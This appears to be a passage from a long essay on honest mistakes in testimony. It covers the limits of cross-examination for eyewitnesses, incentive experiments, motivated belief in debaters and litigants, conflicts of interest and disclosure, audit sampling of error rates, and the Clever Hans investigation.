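The legal system's main safeguard against a bad witness is cross-examination, in which the opposing side's lawyer questions her in front of the jury. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In 1981 the US Supreme Court relied on this view in *Watkins v. Sowders*, holding that defence lawyers could deal with doubtful eyewitness identifications by questioning the witness and pointing out the weaknesses to the jury.

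Epstein thinks the Court expected too much. He cites the legal historian John Langbein, who traces cross-examination by defence lawyers to eighteenth-century England, where it was a response to corrupt witnesses and fraudulent evidence. It suits that purpose because a liar has to invent answers to questions he did not foresee and keep them consistent with what he has already said. But an honestly mistaken witness can answer most questions about the day truthfully from memory, and she can be consistent about the thief's face because she does remember the defendant's.

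Griffin makes a similar argument and adds that the legal process can make the mistake worse. A witness repeats her account to the police, rehearses it with prosecutors and gives it in a solemn courtroom, and each repetition can make her more confident. Jurors take that confidence as a sign that she is right. Griffin also points out that none of the hundreds of wrongful convictions exposed by DNA evidence appears to have resulted from hearsay, while witnesses who gave mistaken evidence in person did far more damage.

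The right to cross-examine can amount to very little in practice. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), a prison guard named Foster had lost part of his memory after a beating. He could not name his attacker when an investigator first visited him in hospital, but two weeks later he named Owens and picked out his photograph. At the trial he remembered making this identification but could not explain what it was based on. He also could not recall his other hospital visitors, or say whether one of them had suggested Owens to him. The Supreme Court decided that the defence had had an adequate chance to cross-examine him. Foster may have been sincere, and he may have been right, but he could not tell the jury where his belief came from, which they needed to know.

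### An experiment with 128 witnesses

Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, tested whether cross-examination helps people tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. They showed 128 students a video of about 90 seconds in which a man switches bags with another passenger at an airport. An experimenter said that the man's bag had contained a bomb and asked each student to pick him out of a set of photographs. Half of the sets included him, and half contained only other people who fitted his description. The experimenter pressed the students to choose somebody, and 64 identified the right man while 64 identified someone else.

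The experimenter then told half of the students in each group, "Good job! You got the guy", and said nothing to the rest. This confirming feedback came after the identification, so it could not affect its accuracy. But earlier research had found that such feedback changes how much certainty witnesses later report. Across more than twenty articles, 6 per cent of mistaken witnesses reported very high confidence without feedback, and about 29 per cent did so with it.

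Each student then testified on camera, and a second experimenter cross-examined them. He asked whether anyone had commented on their choice, pressed those who said yes on whether the comment had influenced their testimony, and told them about the research on feedback. All the students who had received feedback admitted it, and 92 per cent of them eventually accepted that it might have affected them.

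Finally, 128 other participants each watched four witnesses and said whether each identification was accurate. Only half of these evaluators saw the cross-examination. The table gives the percentage of witnesses they believed.

| What happened to the witness | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, cross-examination not shown | 66% | 36% |
| No feedback, cross-examination shown | 75% | 30% |
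| Feedback, cross-examination not shown | 64% | 53% |
| Feedback, cross-examination shown | 72% | 61% |

When witnesses had received feedback, evaluators believed accurate witnesses 11 percentage points more often than mistaken ones, whether or not the evaluators saw the cross-examination. When witnesses had not received feedback, this gap was wider among evaluators who saw the cross-examination, but Lebensfeld and Smalarz did not find any statistically significant effect of cross-examination. The study had only 64 evaluators in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

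Evaluators correctly judged about 69 per cent of the witnesses who had received no feedback, compared with the 54 per cent that people usually manage when judging lies. This complicates Fricker's view that an honest false belief leaves less to notice than a lie. The evaluators probably did well because the mistaken witnesses were unsure of themselves after having to choose from photographs that did not include the culprit. On a ten-point scale, these witnesses rated their certainty at 5.1 on average, against 7.5 for the accurate witnesses. Feedback raised the mistaken witnesses' average to 6.6, and the evaluators' accuracy was only about 55 per cent for witnesses who had received it. The experimenter's remark had not made the witnesses less sincere, but it had made their certainty, one of the few visible signs of competence, less reliable.

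Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest two reasons the cross-examination did not repair the damage. Evaluators may not know how strongly feedback affects a witness. They may also have taken an official's confirmation of the choice as evidence that it was right.

The questions were also weak because they asked witnesses to judge an influence that people cannot observe in themselves. Certainty averaged 7.9 among students who denied that the feedback had affected it, 7.4 among those who admitted a possible effect, and 6.3 among those who had received no feedback. The denials were probably sincere, but they were not evidence that the feedback had no effect. A lawyer who asks an honest witness how reliable she is may likewise get a sincere but mistaken answer.

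### Questions that test the memory

Cross-examination can expose honest mistakes. In the film comedy *My Cousin Vinny*, a defence lawyer tests a witness's eyesight in court and shows that she could not have seen the culprits clearly. He gets another witness to admit that his breakfast took twenty minutes to cook, so the men he saw entering the shop might not have been the ones who fired the shots. Neither witness is lying, and the lawyer does not suggest that they are. He gives the jury facts about how well the witnesses could see and what they could have known, which changes the jury's estimates of h and f in the formula.

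Griffin accepts that careful questions can reveal gaps in testimony and occasionally expose an honest error. In a pre-trial hearing in a Maryland murder case, for example, a chemist admitted under questioning that she did not understand the science behind her own blood tests. But Griffin considers such admissions rare and says expert witnesses more often defend their reports and leave the stand looking more authoritative.

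A 1979 experiment by Gary Wells and colleagues also found a benefit. Some witnesses faced open, undemanding questions and others faced adversarial ones, which sometimes included a false detail. A lawyer might ask, "The person you saw had a jacket on, didn't she?" when the culprit had worn none. Evaluators who saw the adversarial questioning were better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. This does not contradict the 2022 result, because the 1979 questions could test what witnesses remembered, while the 2022 questions dealt mainly with whether feedback had influenced them. However, the questioner has to know what the culprit wore to use a false detail in this way.

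A witness's confidence can also be good evidence, depending on when the police record it. John Wixted and Gary Wells argued in 2017 that confidence is highly informative about accuracy when the police have run the identification properly, though psychologists had taught for decades that the two had little to do with each other. In such an identification, the line-up contains one suspect among people who resemble the description, and the officer in charge does not know which of them is the suspect. The witness receives proper instructions before she looks, and the officer records her confidence as soon as she chooses. Under these conditions, a witness's doubt is a useful warning that she may have chosen the wrong person.

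Mistaken witnesses may be more confident by the time of a trial than they were at first. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe an experiment in which students repeatedly answered the same questions about an event they had seen and grew more confident but no more accurate. The prospect of a check, which makes a liar more careful, can also make an honest witness surer of a mistake. In another experiment, a mock prosecutor told some witnesses to rehearse for a hostile cross-examination. Those who had identified the wrong person became more confident than mistaken witnesses who had not been told this.

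American judges may therefore be using the wrong evidence when they decide whether to admit an identification obtained by a suggestive procedure. In most states they consider five factors, including the witness's certainty, how good a view she had and how closely she was paying attention. Suggestion can inflate her reports of all three, so a procedure that should raise doubts about the identification can also help it pass the test.

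Smalarz has since argued that even early confidence can mislead when something singles out an innocent suspect. If he stands out from the others in the line-up, or the witness has seen his photograph before, he may seem familiar for reasons unconnected with the crime. Good procedure can remove some of these influences, but not all. The 2017 finding is still a strong reason to prefer a witness's first statement of confidence to the one she makes in court, but it doesn't justify treating a confident identification as proof.

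### Whether listeners need to monitor speakers

If watching a speaker for signs of dishonesty works so badly, perhaps listeners can stop doing it. Several philosophers share Fricker's demand that listeners stay alert to signs of insincerity or incompetence. Some defend it by appealing to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. In *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, Herbert (2025) replies that if reliability is what matters, monitoring is unnecessary for knowledge.

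Herbert begins with the social norm of telling the truth. People who break it feel guilt or shame, their victims resent them, and others disapprove. Most people also come to want to follow the norm for its own sake, so lies are unusual. He compares the listener to a blindfolded person drawing from a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. Inspecting each marble would help her pick red ones, but she will usually pick red without looking. In the same way, a listener who believes everything she hears will mostly believe truths.

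Herbert draws a second argument from the experiments on lie detection. Levine and colleagues found that people judge honesty more accurately when more of the statements they hear are honest, largely because they tend to believe what they are told. A defender of monitoring could say that it works outside the laboratory, where lies are rarer. Herbert replies, following Michaelian, that if enough speakers are honest for monitoring to be reliable, then blind trust is reliable too.

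Herbert grants for the sake of argument that monitoring is still the more reliable of the two, but denies that knowledge requires the best available method. If Katya tells Fatima that she had pasta three nights ago, Fatima can learn this from her even though Katya's food diary would be a safer source. If new spectacles could make everyone's eyesight more accurate, people without them would still know what they saw. Herbert leaves open whether monitoring can be defended on other grounds, for instance that a rational person's beliefs should fit together.

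His argument is persuasive about lies, but he moves too quickly from a high rate of honesty to a high rate of truth. He recognises that people make honest mistakes, and his definition of monitoring includes watching for incompetence. But the norm he describes mainly affects whether people say what they believe. If every speaker were sincere but only 60 per cent of their beliefs on some subject were true, a listener who trusted them all would be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

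Herbert also draws on the philosopher Mona Simion, who argues that speakers generally follow a stricter norm of asserting only what they know. If they succeeded, their honest assertions would also be true. But people who are honestly mistaken think they know, so they speak with a clear conscience, and the fear of disapproval does not stop them.

The claim that monitoring is reliable only where blind trust is also reliable rests on studies of lying, and it may not hold for mistakes. Half of the airport witnesses were wrong, so an evaluator who believed all of them would have been right half the time. Evaluators who watched the witnesses and judged without feedback were right about 69 per cent of the time. Herbert could fairly reply that 69 per cent is too low for knowledge, and that the experimenters chose the proportion of mistaken witnesses. He could add that everyday conversation is mostly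 about things people get right, such as what they had for dinner. On such subjects a listener can safely do without monitoring. But when a stranger describes a face he saw for a few seconds, his honesty is not enough to make blind trust reliable, and the listener has good reason to ask how well he could see.

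## Incentives as a cause and a cure of honest mistakes

A listener who doubts a speaker's competence could try to improve it by paying for accuracy. This works on careless mistakes, which more effort would remove. A bookkeeper who drops a digit while adding up a column in a hurry will add it up twice if a wrong total would cost her a bonus. But if she has converted every foreign invoice at last year's exchange rate, believing it to be this year's, adding the column again will give her the same wrong total and make her surer of it. She has no reason to check the rate because she doesn't realize it is out of date.

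### Paying for accuracy

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested how much large rewards improve people's answers. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a typical student's monthly income was about $120. Each student answered two questions with no bonus, then two of another kind with a bonus for a correct answer. The bonus was about $1.30 in some sessions, chosen at random, and about $130 in the others.

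The questions were of four kinds, each with a well-known wrong answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10. Another question described a cancer that 1 per cent of women have and a test that is positive for 80 per cent of women with the cancer and 9.6 per cent of those without it. A woman who tests positive has about an 8 per cent chance of having the cancer, but people usually give a far higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is.

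In the third task, students saw four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown. They had to turn over only the cards that could test the claim that every even-numbered card is green on the back. The right choice is 8 and brown, but people often choose 8 and green. The students also did two of the tasks in more familiar forms, the cancer task with counts of people instead of percentages and the card task with drinkers in a bar instead of numbers and colours.

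| Task | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus, in percentage points | Extra time taken with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, or a similar puzzle | 38% | +9.9 | 35% |
| Rare events, in percentages | 11% | −2.7 (not significant) | 47% |
| Rare events, in counts | 25% | +7.5 (not significant) | 52% |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 19% | −4.8 (not significant) | 30% |
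| Cards with drinkers in a bar | 59% | +2.8 (not significant) | 28% |

The fourth kind of question tested whether an irrelevant number affects an estimate. The experimenters derived a number from each student's telephone number and year of birth. They asked, for example, whether light takes more or fewer minutes than this number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and then asked for an exact estimate. With the small bonus, estimates rose by 0.49 for every extra point in the irrelevant number. With the large bonus, they rose by 0.51, although students took 24 per cent longer to answer.

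Students offered the large bonus clearly tried harder, spending about 40 per cent longer on each question over all the tasks. Their answers improved significantly only on puzzles like the bat and ball, where a student who stops to check can see that 10 and 110 do not add up to 110. The cancer question has no such check. Enke and colleagues suggest that the students needed the right way of looking at the problem, which effort does not easily supply. They also asked 68 researchers and students of economics to predict the results, who on average expected the hundredfold increase to improve performance by about a quarter.

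The study was large enough to rule out gains of more than about 4 points on the two abstract tasks, but not gains of 14 to 18 points on the familiar ones. The students also had to work out their answers without outside help. Outside a laboratory, someone with $130 at stake might look up the formula or ask a statistician, and she might take a course if the reward were long-standing. But she would first have to suspect that she needed help. Enke and colleagues asked the students to rate their confidence from 0 to 7, and the average was 6.2 for the card tasks and 5.3 for the cancer question and others like it. Most of their answers to both were wrong, and larger bonuses barely changed their confidence.

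### Penalising every false statement

An employer who cannot tell lies from mistakes might penalise both. Suppose a valuer earns $20 for each painting she appraises for an auction house. The house rechecks one appraisal in five and charges her $400 if it finds an error. If her chance of being wrong is e, her average penalty per appraisal is 0.2 × $400 × e, or $80e. The work pays only if this is less than $20, so she will refuse any painting on which her chance of error exceeds 25 per cent.

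Suppose an auction house penalises an appraiser's errors heavily enough to deter most liars. If she knows she is wrong about 30 per cent of watercolours, and can therefore expect to lose an average of $4 on each one she appraises, she will stop appraising them, even though she never intended to lie. The house then loses an opinion that would have been right 70 per cent of the time.

A colleague is wrong about 40 per cent of watercolours but sincerely believes the figure is 5 per cent. He carries on because he expects to make $16 on each appraisal. He actually loses $12 on average, and only a run of charges might teach him that he is not as good as he thinks. If the house employs equal numbers of valuers like these two, 35 per cent of their watercolour appraisals are wrong before the penalty. Afterwards the cautious valuers stop appraising watercolours, and the error rate rises to 40 per cent.

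The penalty would raise the average quality if valuers knew their own error rates, because those who made the most mistakes would drop out. It also discourages guessing, because someone who picks at random between two answers knows that she will be wrong half the time and can expect to lose $20 on average each time she answers.

A better scheme lets a speaker state how sure she is. The employer offers her a prize, and if she gives a claim probability r, she wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the claim is true and 1 − r² if it is false. If she is 70 per cent sure, her overall chance of winning is 79 per cent if she reports 70, 75 per cent if she reports 50, and 70 per cent if she pretends to be certain. She therefore has no reason to hide her doubts or her opinion. But the colleague who is sincerely 95 per cent sure will report 95, and the listener will be no better informed unless she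 has a record of how often his confident claims turned out to be true.

### How interests shape honest beliefs

These rewards all depend on being right. Many speakers instead gain when the listener believes a particular answer, whether or not it is true. This can make a speaker lie, but it can also change what he believes.

Researchers can observe this at debating competitions, because the organisers assign speakers to a side at random and give them 15 minutes to prepare. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. They asked debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the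 Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for Britain. Debaters also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win at least half of the debates in other rooms. The researchers rewarded accuracy with the scheme just described for the valuers.

Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those proposing the motion rated facts that favoured it 7.2 percentage points more likely than its opponents did. They also rated their side's chance of winning in the other rooms 5.9 points higher. An hour of debate taught them more of the other side's arguments but did not significantly narrow either gap. At two of the tournaments, the researchers raised some of the prizes from 5 to 50 euros. The gap in factual beliefs stayed at about 8 points, while the gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, a change that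 could have been due to chance.

Because the debaters were randomly assigned to sides, their earlier opinions cannot explain the gaps. They also stood to lose money by misreporting their beliefs, so most of the answers were probably sincere. The effect was modest, in that a debater who would otherwise have given a 50 per cent chance that a fact that helped their side was true gave it about 54. The gap in factual beliefs was about half as large among more experienced debaters as among the others, but the gap in confidence was no smaller.

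Schwardmann and colleagues also asked the judges at the two online tournaments to predict the debaters' answers. The judges expected a gap in factual beliefs of 10.5 points, when the actual gap was 7.8, and were almost exactly right about confidence. A listener who knows which side a speaker is on may therefore be able to correct for a bias that the speaker cannot remove.

The gap was wider in simulated lawsuits. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Half played plaintiffs suing for $100,000 and half played defendants. Before negotiating in pairs, the students guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, with a reward for coming close. The judge had awarded $30,560, and the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants'. Of these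 pairs, 35 per cent failed to settle within half an hour, even though delay cost both parties money.

Other pairs first listed the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between their guesses averaged $4,676, and only 4 per cent failed to settle. In earlier work by the same group, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. That would explain why listing weaknesses helped when a warning did not, since the listing made each student consider evidence she had been overlooking.

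The comparison involved only 49 pairs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated an earlier experiment from the series, in which some students learned their role before reading the case and others afterwards. The results largely matched the original, but the effects were about half as large, according to Schwardmann and colleagues.

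Arguing for one side may bias a speaker's judgement even without a reward for winning. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 law students who acted out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading, in roles assigned more or less at random. Afterwards they predicted how the real Court would decide. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. In two of the six semesters, Spamann reminded half of the students that he now wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer", but the reminder had no detectable effect.

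Spamann avoids calling this motivated reasoning because other experiments have shown that the bias persists after the role ends, when the person no longer has a reason to distort anything. Arguing for one side may simply leave a person knowing more good arguments for it. So some of these mistakes may not be motivated beliefs in the strict sense. A listener can discount them in the same way if she knows what the speaker has been arguing for as well as who pays him.

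Exposing an informant's interest is therefore still of some use against honest mistakes. Suppose a disinterested adviser comes to believe a claim 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is false. His sincere statement has a likelihood ratio of 9. If an interest in the claim raises those figures to 95 and 30 per cent, the ratio falls to about 3.2. A listener who started at even odds should then be 76 per cent confident in the claim instead of 90, and she can make this correction without deciding whether he is a liar.

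### Companies that sponsor research

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, covers 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by drug and medical device makers with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. The estimate for harms was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship mattered.

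These ratios do not show how many of the sponsored researchers were sincere. Medical Xpress (2017) lists the ways the reviewers thought a sponsor could influence a study, from the choice of question and design to selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Researchers can do most of these things cynically or in good faith. A researcher who believes in a new drug may honestly think that a low dose of the old one is a fair comparison.

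The difference in results could also arise without bias, if companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. Cochrane's reviewers nevertheless concluded that bias was present. They also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, which the choice of promising drugs would not easily explain. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

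How far a reader should discount a sponsored trial depends on where the extra favourable results come from. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent trials give a favourable result for 80 per cent of the drugs that work and 20 per cent of those that do not. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and half of all results are favourable. If sponsorship multiplies that share by 1.27, it rises to 63.5 per cent. If all the extra favourable results came from useless drugs, 47 per cent of useless drugs would get one, and the ratio would fall to 1.7. If the sponsors had only picked better drugs to test, the ratio would still be 4.

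The usual checks of a study's methods did not reveal the problem. Sponsored studies did as well as others on standard measures of methodological quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. Knowing the sponsor therefore gave readers information they could not get from those checks. But in 2017 few journals required a description of the sponsor's role, according to Medical Xpress.

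### Hiring people who already believe

An interest can also affect what a listener hears without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a construction company faces a lawsuit over a bridge, and its lawyers ask ten engineers whether the design was safe. Eight say no and two say yes. The lawyers hire one of the two to testify. He is sincere, and his belief is not motivated by the fee, because he formed it before anyone offered him one and would hold it anyway.

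An engineer's sincere testimony can be poor evidence if lawyers chose him for his opinion. Suppose each engineer, working independently, judges a design correctly four times in five. If a court picked one at random, his opinion that the bridge was safe would have a likelihood ratio of 4. But lawyers who can ask ten engineers will almost certainly find one who says "safe" if the bridge is safe, and have an 89 per cent chance of finding one if it is not. The likelihood ratio for their witness's opinion is therefore only about 1.1. The jury could not discover this by examining his motives or his competence, which is as good as any other engineer's. They would have to know that the lawyers chose him for his opinion and how many others they had asked.

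The linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky made a similar point to the BBC journalist Andrew Marr in 1996. When Marr objected that he did not censor himself, Chomsky replied that he was sure Marr believed what he was saying, but that Marr would not have had that job if he had believed something different.

Selection also makes motivated belief hard to measure in working life. Spamann notes that practising lawyers' predictions lean towards their own side, but that lawyers partly choose which side to work for. Random assignment removed this problem for the debaters and law students. Outside experiments, a company may hire someone because he already believes in its product, and his salary may then strengthen that belief.

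### Honest people who repeat a lie

Sometimes the person who stands to gain from a false claim is someone the listener never meets. In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over its marketing. It admitted that some of its staff, intending to defraud or mislead, had promoted the drug as less addictive than other painkillers. If a doctor with no ties to the company believed them and reassured her patients, she was honestly repeating a lie, as the pilot Dyer may have done at Raleigh's trial.

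A salesman who would call a drug safe whether or not it was provides no evidence that it is. A doctor who honestly repeats his claim adds none unless she has evidence of her own, for example from following patients who took the drug. If she only repeats it, she risks lending the claim her reputation without saying where it came from. A patient would not discover this by examining her finances and would need to ask how she knew. A claim can pass through several people in this way, so exposing the last speaker's incentives is useful only if the listener can also trace the claim back to the person who first made it.

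Defamation law gives an honest speaker a reason to check a rumour before passing it on. In English and American law, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as if he had made it himself, even if he names his source. The rule helps most when the speaker has some doubt about the story and can easily investigate it. If he has no doubt, he will repeat it anyway, and if checking is difficult, he may keep quiet even when the story is true.

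### What happens after disclosure

Listeners often learn about a speaker's interest from a disclosure, which many conflict-of-interest rules require. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effect of such disclosures in 2005. They asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, and paid them for accuracy. An adviser who had examined the jar closely gave each estimator a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's answer was accurate, and others when it was high. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about the incentive for high answers.

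Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed gave more inflated figures than advisers whose conflict stayed hidden. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they did worse with disclosure than without it. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the expected discount and partly because they felt freer to do so once the estimators had been warned.

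Both explanations involve an adviser who knows he is exaggerating. An adviser who sincerely believes an inflated figure has no reason to inflate it further after a disclosure, so notices might do less harm when the error is honest. The experiment was not designed to separate the two kinds of adviser. A sincere adviser could cause a different problem. Like the litigants who thought they were immune, he may believe that the payment has not affected him and assure the listener of this.

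Later work identified conditions in which disclosure helps or harms. In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people could feel more pressure to follow advice after the adviser had disclosed a conflict, even though they trusted it less, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. This may help prevent honest mistakes, since an adviser who never takes the commission has one less reason to talk himself into a belief.

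Even a listener who responds calmly has to decide how much to discount the advice, and a notice that an adviser "may receive a commission" gives her almost no basis for deciding. A comparison would help her more, such as how often advisers on commission and other advisers each recommend the product.

### Whether a motive counts against a belief

Some philosophers would object to this line of inquiry because showing why someone holds a belief does not show that the belief is false. Arguing as if it did is the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis complained in the 1940s that people had stopped proving their opponents wrong and instead assumed it, then explained the cause of the error. He pointed out that anyone can use this method against anyone else.

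Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that the wiring in her flat is safe. He believes it, and replacing the wiring would cost him $30,000. She knows that the wiring is safe in 80 per cent of buildings like hers. The same statement from a disinterested person, with a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise her confidence to 97 per cent. If the landlord would have believed the wiring was safe whatever its condition, the ratio for his statement is 1, and she should stay at 80 per cent. In that case his interest has removed the support his belief would have given the claim, but it is not evidence of danger, so she would commit the genetic fallacy if she concluded that the wiring was probably unsafe.

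The objection is therefore correct about truth, but a listener who relies on testimony uses the speaker's belief as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on what produced the belief. Interests seldom influence people as much as they do this landlord. The debaters' beliefs moved by only a few points, so a tenant who treated every interested speaker's word as worthless would discard much good information. She would also have to question her own beliefs, since wanting to break her lease would give her a motive to believe that the wiring is dangerous.

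The landlord's hopes have less bearing on evidence he can show her. If he produces a recent certificate from an electrician, his hopes do not change what the electrician measured. She might still ask whether he had called in other electricians first and kept only the report he liked.

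## Checking the claim instead of the speaker

An electrician who tests the landlord's claim that the wiring is safe doesn't need to know whether he is lying, mistaken or guessing. Suppose her test passes 95 per cent of safe installations and 5 per cent of dangerous ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 19, regardless of the landlord's sincerity or competence. If the tenant was 80 per cent confident that the wiring was safe before the test, he should be about 99 per cent confident after a pass and about 17 per cent confident after a fail.

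### What a check does

Checks reduce false statements. A speaker who expects a check may decide not to lie. The check may also expose a false statement, and a speaker who hears the result may be more accurate next time.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 expense claims a year and checks 200 of them at random. With the $100 gain and $400 fine from the earlier example, checking one claim in five is just enough to make lying unprofitable. The 200 checks may therefore deter every lie, including those that would have been in the 800 unchecked claims.

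Now suppose that an honest travel clerk files all 1,000 claims and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, which makes 50 false claims. A threat can't stop her from filing these because she doesn't know which ones they are. The checks find about 10, so the office still pays about 40 false claims, even if it has no liars left.

A heavier fine would not help with those 40, because an honest mistake is found only if somebody checks that claim or discovers its cause. It could also make matters worse. If the office raised the fine to $900, it could deter liars while checking only 100 claims, but it would then find about 5 of the clerk's errors and miss the other 45.

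Whether the 10 corrections also improve the other claims depends on what caused the errors. If the clerk occasionally mistypes a digit, learning about 10 slips won't help her find the other 40. If all 50 errors come from using last year's exchange rate, she can correct the rest once the auditors explain one of them. Even if only five claims contained this fault, a random sample of 200 would have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But an auditor who corrects the payment without telling the clerk loses this benefit.

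A liar, unlike a sincerely mistaken informant, can use the results of a check to lie better. If the check exposes his invented taxi ride but not his invented dinner, he learns which kind of story to invent next time.

### Measuring an honest speaker's error rate

In one respect, honest mistakes are easier to measure than lies, because they don't shift to avoid inspection. A liar can claim $49 if auditors examine only claims above $50, or invent a stay at a foreign hotel if they never call one. If the office stops checking, lies may return, but the clerk's error rate should stay about the same as long as her work does, because she isn't trying to hide her mistakes. The office can therefore use a spring audit to estimate her error rate in the autumn.

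If a random sample of 200 of an informant's claims contains 10 errors, the best estimate of her error rate is 5 per cent. The sample might contain unusually few or unusually many errors by chance, so statisticians would give a range of about 2 to 9 per cent. A rate below this range would produce 10 or more errors in such a sample less than one time in forty, and a rate above it would produce 10 or fewer just as rarely.

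The clerk may still make errors even if all 200 randomly sampled claims are correct. If she were wrong 1.5 per cent of the time, the chance of a sample with no errors would be 0.985 to the power of 200, or about 5 per cent. The office can therefore be fairly confident that her error rate is at most about 1.5 per cent, which could still mean 15 false claims in 1,000.

These ranges depend almost entirely on how many claims the auditors check, not on how many were filed. If the clerk filed 100,000 claims, 200 random checks with 10 errors would still put her error rate at between 2 and 9 per cent. A small sample can therefore measure honest error in a very large body of claims, but it corrects little of it, since these checks would find only 10 of about 5,000 errors. They would also deter few liars, because with one claim in 500 checked, the fine needed to deter a $100 lie would be almost $50,000.

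The office can use the estimate to decide whether to check the remaining 800 claims. At the earlier costs of $5 for a check and $100 for each undetected error, checking them all would cost $4,000. It would save $4,000 if the error rate is 5 per cent, $1,600 if it is 2 per cent and $7,200 if it is 9 per cent, so the office might sensibly check another few hundred before deciding about the rest.

All these figures assume that the auditors catch every error in the claims they check. If they miss half, the 200 claims probably contained about 20 errors rather than the 10 they found, which would put the clerk's true error rate nearer 10 per cent.

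### Clever Hans

An investigation in Berlin in 1904 first checked a speaker's honesty and then his claim. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Asked to add two-fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine-tenths. He also seemed to read German, tell the time and know the date of any day in the year.

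Von Osten charged visitors nothing and let other people question the horse. That July a zoologist and explorer named Schillings arrived as a sceptic, but he soon got correct answers himself, even when von Osten was away. Some scientists concluded that the horse could think, while other people decided that Schillings must be part of a fraud.

In September, 13 men met to look for tricks. They included a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. Different men watched von Osten's head, his eyes and each of his hands, while the circus manager watched his behaviour as a whole. They detected no signals and cleared von Osten of trickery. They also ruled out "unintentional signs of the kind which are at present familiar" and called for further investigation. Many people wrongly took them to have said that Hans could think.

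The same kind of scrutiny had exposed a real trickster. A mare called Rosa performed in a Berlin variety theatre. Her exhibitor stood upright while she tapped, then bent forward when he wanted her to stop. People in front could not see the movement, but Stumpf, who sat to one side, saw it every time. Another member of the commission had noticed it too.

Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, tested the horse that autumn. He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it, alternating them so that a tired or moody horse could not explain the failures. In one task, an experimenter showed Hans a card with a number that only he, the horse, could see. In another, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so neither man knew the sum.

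| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 8% of 49 trials | 98% of 42 trials |
| Finding a written word among several | 0 of 12 trials | 14 of 14 trials |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 trials | 29 of 31 trials |

In one series, von Osten asked the questions himself. Hans tapped 14 for an 8 on a card that von Osten had not seen, then tapped 8 once von Osten had looked at it.

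The horse's admirers explained such failures by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner did not know the answer, lost respect for him and played games. This would explain the results in the table, but not what happened when Hans wore large blinders and the questioner, who knew the answer, stood beside him and spoke to him. Hans was right in 2 of the 35 trials in which he could not see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of the 56 in which he could.

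The first blinders were too small. In 39 of 108 trials with them, the observers could not decide whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he answered 72 per cent of these correctly. Von Osten counted these uncertain trials as ones in which the horse could not see. By his count, Hans answered correctly about half the time without seeing anyone, which would have seemed to rule out a visual signal.

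Pfungst eventually spotted the signal. After asking a question, von Osten bent very slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked upwards and Hans stopped. Pfungst estimated that the jerk was a fifth of a millimetre at most.

The questioner's head might have moved because the horse had stopped, so two observers with stopwatches timed the man and the horse separately. When Pfungst or Schillings asked the questions, the man moved first in at least 74 per cent of the trials in every series. The timings for von Osten were much less consistent, which Pfungst attributed to how small his movements were. Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements deliberately, which let him get any answer he wanted from the horse without asking a question.

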